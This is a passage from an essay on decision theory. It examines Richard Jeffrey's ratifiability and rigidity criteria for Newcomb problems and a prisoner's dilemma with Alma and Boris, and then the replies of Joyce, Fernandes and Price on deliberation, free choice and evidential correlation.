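| 997 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,997 | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.9% | $1,500 | $1,000 |

Taking one box has higher desirability until the difference falls to 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. Jeffrey says that if t counts thousandths of a minute, the agent prefers taking both boxes after deliberating for a minute. By then she is so sure of the urn's contents that drawing a "1" would hardly change her opinion of them, and she would still expect the predictor to have drawn a "2".

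The correlation fades just as quickly if her opinion shifts towards an urn full of "1" tickets. She again ends up preferring both boxes, but now she is almost certain she will take only one. If her preferences guide her opinion, her opinion shifts this way from the start, because taking one box is initially worth more. She then gets stuck at about one chance in a thousand of taking both, the kind of stalemate Skyrms described.

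If she is sure that all the tickets have the same number, the correlation doesn't fade, and taking one box looks better up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey grants that this makes sense in the abstract, but finds it "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

Jeffrey's case against Newcomb problems depends on this judgment. Huttegger notes that if the probabilities given the acts do stay fixed, deliberation almost always leads to taking one box. An agent with those beliefs would meet Jeffrey's criterion for a decision, and his 1965 rule would recommend one box. He can call her beliefs implausible, but he can't deny that she faces a decision.

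### Alma and Boris

Jeffrey treats the prisoners in the same way, as sharing some characteristic that gives each the same probability of confessing. Once we know what it is, their acts are independent. Hofstadter took this characteristic to be rationality. In the comparison with two children doing the same sum, the hidden state might be that both are likely to get the right answer and that the answer is even.

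Hofstadter thought this kind of likeness justified staying silent. Jeffrey replies that Hofstadter treats the link between the prisoners' acts as fixed, although it weakens as Alma becomes surer of what she will do. Jeffrey's payoffs are 0 for staying silent alone, 1 if both confess, 10 if both stay silent and 11 for confessing alone. Silence is then more desirable only if Alma's confession raises the probability of Boris's by more than 10 percentage points. In the urn model, the increase is no longer large enough at t = 7, when Alma is 89 per cent likely to confess.

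With the prison terms used so far, confessing would be the better choice from the start. An agent with no idea what the urn contains expects the two draws to match with probability 2/3, which is less than the 10/13 required for silence to be worthwhile.

Jeffrey doesn't advise Alma to confess. He says her trouble is "ignorance of which allele is moving her", not indecision. The word "allele", meaning a version of a gene, comes from the smoking example.

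This is harder to accept for Alma than for the smoker, because working through a problem is a normal way to decide something, even if one's upbringing makes the answer predictable. Jeffrey allows that ordinary deliberation may also be an attempt to find out what sort of person one is. But in ordinary cases, the sort of person one is affects the outcome only through what one does. Alma's way of thinking is also a sign of how Boris will act, whatever she does. If Boris had learned to think somewhere else, Jeffrey would have to say that Alma was making a decision, even if she reasoned in exactly the same way.

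### Does this dispose of van Fraassen's case?

Jeffrey doesn't apply his final view to van Fraassen's case in *Decision*. To see what would happen if he did, we can add the gas and the truth drug to the urn example. Suppose that Alma and Boris each draw a ticket that determines only what they decide. Then, with probability 0.01, the gas silences both, and with probability 0.01, the truth drug makes both confess. Let Alma's opinion shift towards an urn in which every ticket says "confess".

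| Chance that Alma decides to confess | Boris confesses, if she confesses | Boris confesses, if she is silent | Difference | Difference without pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 91% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.001 |

Without the pushes, the correlation fades as Jeffrey described. With them, it weakens and then becomes much stronger than at the start, because once Alma is nearly sure to decide on confessing, her silence would again be a sign of gas. In the last row, with the usual prison terms, silence is worth -1.80 and confessing -4.00, the same values as when the prisoners decided independently.

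The probabilities of Boris's act given Alma's don't stay fixed, so by Jeffrey's criterion she isn't deciding whether to confess. In one sense, this would answer van Fraassen's counterexample, since the theory can't be wrong about a decision she isn't making.

Jeffrey denies that the smoker has a decision because the gene keeps the smoker's chance of continuing between 50 and 90 per cent. But this reason doesn't apply to the gas, which doesn't influence what Alma decides. She can make her confession 99 per cent likely by deciding to confess, or 1 per cent likely by deciding not to.

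By this criterion, she and Boris would not be making decisions even if they were strangers in a building with bad pipes. Suppose that his decision is independent of hers and that he is equally likely to decide either way. As her chance of deciding to confess rises from 50 to 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent, the probability that he confesses if she is silent falls from 49 to 45, 25 and 4 per cent.

Jeffrey said that rigidity only has to hold within rough limits, like the load limit of a bridge. The last set of probabilities is fairly steady until Alma is 90 per cent likely to decide to confess. But she has to go beyond 90 per cent to make up her mind, because Jeffrey expects the probability of the chosen act to end up close to 1.

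A better defence is to apply the criterion to Alma's decisions instead of her acts. If Boris decides independently, he is 50 per cent likely to confess whether she decides to confess or to stay silent, and this doesn't change as she becomes more certain. Alma then does face a decision, and the 1965 rule favours deciding to confess by about 3.4 years. Jeffrey comes close to this view when he says that calling an act an option is shorthand for saying that the agent can give the act a probability near 1. In Alma's case, the option would be to confess with a probability of 99 per cent.

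So Jeffrey's final view can handle the gas, but it still needs something like the distinction between decision and performance that he introduced for the ratifiability test. If the prisoners also think alike, the criterion fails again for a prisoner's decisions, because the link between the two prisoners weakens as she makes up her mind.

### Joyce's reply

According to Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Jeffrey objected that people in Newcomb problems know too much about their own actions to be choosing freely. Joyce replied in 2007 that when someone chooses freely, her holding a belief about what she is choosing is evidence that the belief is true.

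*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains a version of this idea that Joyce published in 2002. Someone makes a promise by saying "I promise", however unlikely it was beforehand that she would. Joyce thought that deciding is similar. If Alma comes to believe that she is deciding to confess, that belief is her decision, so it can't be wrong. If she expects to carry the decision out, she also has strong new evidence that she will confess. What she knew about people like herself doesn't stop her from deciding either way.

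If this is right, the four conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's argument can't hold Alma at 50 per cent. They describe her beliefs before she decides, and some of them must change when she does. Joyce doesn't require them to be the ones that Jeffrey's criterion allows to change. In his 2009 talk, Joyce returns to the agent who may have a brain lesion and is deciding whether to shoot a king, and he compares two ways of deliberating:

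- If the probabilities of the lesion given her acts stay fixed, as in Jeffrey's real decisions, she ends up 60 per cent likely to shoot.
- If the probabilities of her acts given the lesion stay fixed, as with Jeffrey's smoker, she ends up 40 per cent likely to shoot.

Joyce counts both as deliberation. He associates the first with a "libertarian" conception of free will, on which the lesion doesn't limit what she can do, and the second with a "compatibilist" one, on which her act can be free even though the lesion partly causes it. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first. So for him, the pattern that Jeffrey took as the mark of a Newcomb problem is compatible with making a choice.

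Fernandes doubts that beliefs can play this role. In one of her examples, a boy called Carlo has learned that he gets whatever present he expects for Christmas, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed he was getting a toy bear, his belief would be true and he would have evidence for it. But he doesn't have that evidence yet, so he isn't justified in forming the belief. Similarly, Alma's belief that she will confess might be well supported once she has it, yet she might not be justified in forming it now.

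Fernandes prefers to explain an agent's apparent freedom partly by her ignorance of what she will decide. This would also answer Jeffrey in many cases. Alma may know a lot about how like-minded prisoners behave without knowing what she will decide.

Price accepts Joyce's point but thinks it helps the evidential theorist. If a deliberating agent may set aside earlier evidence about what she will do, she may also ignore any correlation that depends on that evidence. Price's test is whether the correlation would remain if a random device assigned people their acts. People who gave up smoking because of a coin toss would be just as likely to have Fisher's gene as anyone else. An evidential theorist can therefore ignore the gene and agree with the causal theorist. If a predictor could foresee even the result of the toss, the correlation would remain, and Price would take one box.

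If the coin determined whether Alma actually speaks, her silence would not be evidence of gas. If it determined only her decision, the gas would still keep some prisoners assigned to confess from speaking, and their silence would be evidence about their partners. Price's test therefore protects the 1965 rule from correlated slips only if the test rules out slips or the rule evaluates decisions rather than acts.

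Joyce's reply has a similar limit. However firmly Alma decides to confess, her belief that she will confess can't make confessing more than 99 per cent likely, because her decision has no effect on the gas. Joyce can maintain that she faces a real decision, but he was defending causal decision theory, and the 1965 rule still favours silence even if his reply is right.
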